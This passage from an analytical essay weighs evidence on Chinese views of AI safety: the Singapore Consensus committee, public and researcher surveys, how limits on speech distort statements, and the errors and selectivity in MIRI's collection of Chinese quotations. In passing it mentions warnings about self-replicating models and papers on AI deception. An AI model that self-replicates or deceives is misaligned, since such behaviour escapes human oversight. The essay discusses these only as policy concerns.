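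Chinese scientists do some of this work with foreign colleagues. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out research priorities drawn up after a meeting in May, days after Trump left Beijing. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese organisations, including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. All took part as individuals. Their participation is good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists want to work with foreigners on safety and that the state lets them, but it does not commit any ministry.

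### Surveys and constrained speech

Surveys of the Chinese public mostly measure enthusiasm for AI products. Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024, and 83% of its Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have "more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question also did not cover frontier models, and someone who likes a translation app may still want limits on an AI that can attack a power grid. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI*, Tse described real anxiety about jobs alongside the optimism.

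Evidence on researchers is older and less direct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Katja Grace and colleagues reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of this within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The Asian figure is not specific to China, and the question covered timing rather than danger. At most, the answers cast doubt on the idea that Asian researchers worry less because they expect powerful AI later.

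Limits on speech in China would affect even a well-designed survey. Respondents know that the Party promotes AI, so optimism is the safe answer. But the pressure is much stronger on some subjects than on others. An engineer who publicly objected to the CAC's political tests would be challenging the Party, while one who warned about self-replicating models would be repeating what TC260 has published since 2024. Chinese engineers' silence about the political tests is therefore almost no evidence of what they think of them. Their warnings about catastrophe are better evidence, since nobody obliges them to write papers on AI deception.

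The timing of a statement also affects how much it reveals about the speaker's own views. Zeng Yi signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, which Zhou Hongyi opposed. Zeng gained no obvious political advantage from signing, so his signature is good evidence of what he believes. An official who calls for human control of AI after July 2026 is quoting Xi. That official may be equally sincere, but outsiders can't tell from the words alone.

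### Choosing the quotations

Many Chinese statements can be quoted as evidence that China is ready to cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page collection of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries" and the Chinese UN ambassador's statement to the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

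MIRI's quotations are real, and they show that Chinese leaders do talk about these dangers. But the selection makes China look closer to accepting limits than it is. MIRI traces China's willingness to cooperate back to the 2017 AI plan without mentioning that the plan's main goal was to lead the world by 2030. It quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative on an international institution but omits the protest against "unilateral coercive measures". It also places professors who speak only for themselves beside the president and the premier. The only specific limit in the collection that the Chinese government has accepted is in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

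MIRI also gets some details wrong. It says CnAISDA was founded in June 2025, but the network launched in Paris that February. It also says thirty countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, when the signatories were 28 countries and the European Union. These errors are small, but a reader relying on the list as a record of Chinese policy couldn't detect them.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework is much better evidence of what Chinese regulators worry about than the hostile Global Times editorial on Amodei's essay, which gives a tabloid's opinion of an American executive. TC260 published the framework the day after the editorial but had obviously written it long before the essay appeared, so it was not a reply to Amodei. The framework does not call for a slowdown, so the regulators' concern about the danger does not mean that China supports slowing AI development.

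Chinese AI companies seem to make at least some of their own decisions about safety. The Communist Party can certainly give them orders, but if it directed everything they did about safety, it would be odd for five of the ten leading developers to publish evaluations and the other five not to. A foreign laboratory or testing institute might therefore be able to influence some of these decisions without waiting for the Chinese and American governments to agree. *Red Lines* (2026), a careful assessment of Chinese AI as a threat to the United States from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, can mislead on this point because it describes the Party as collapsing the boundaries between state, military and private companies.
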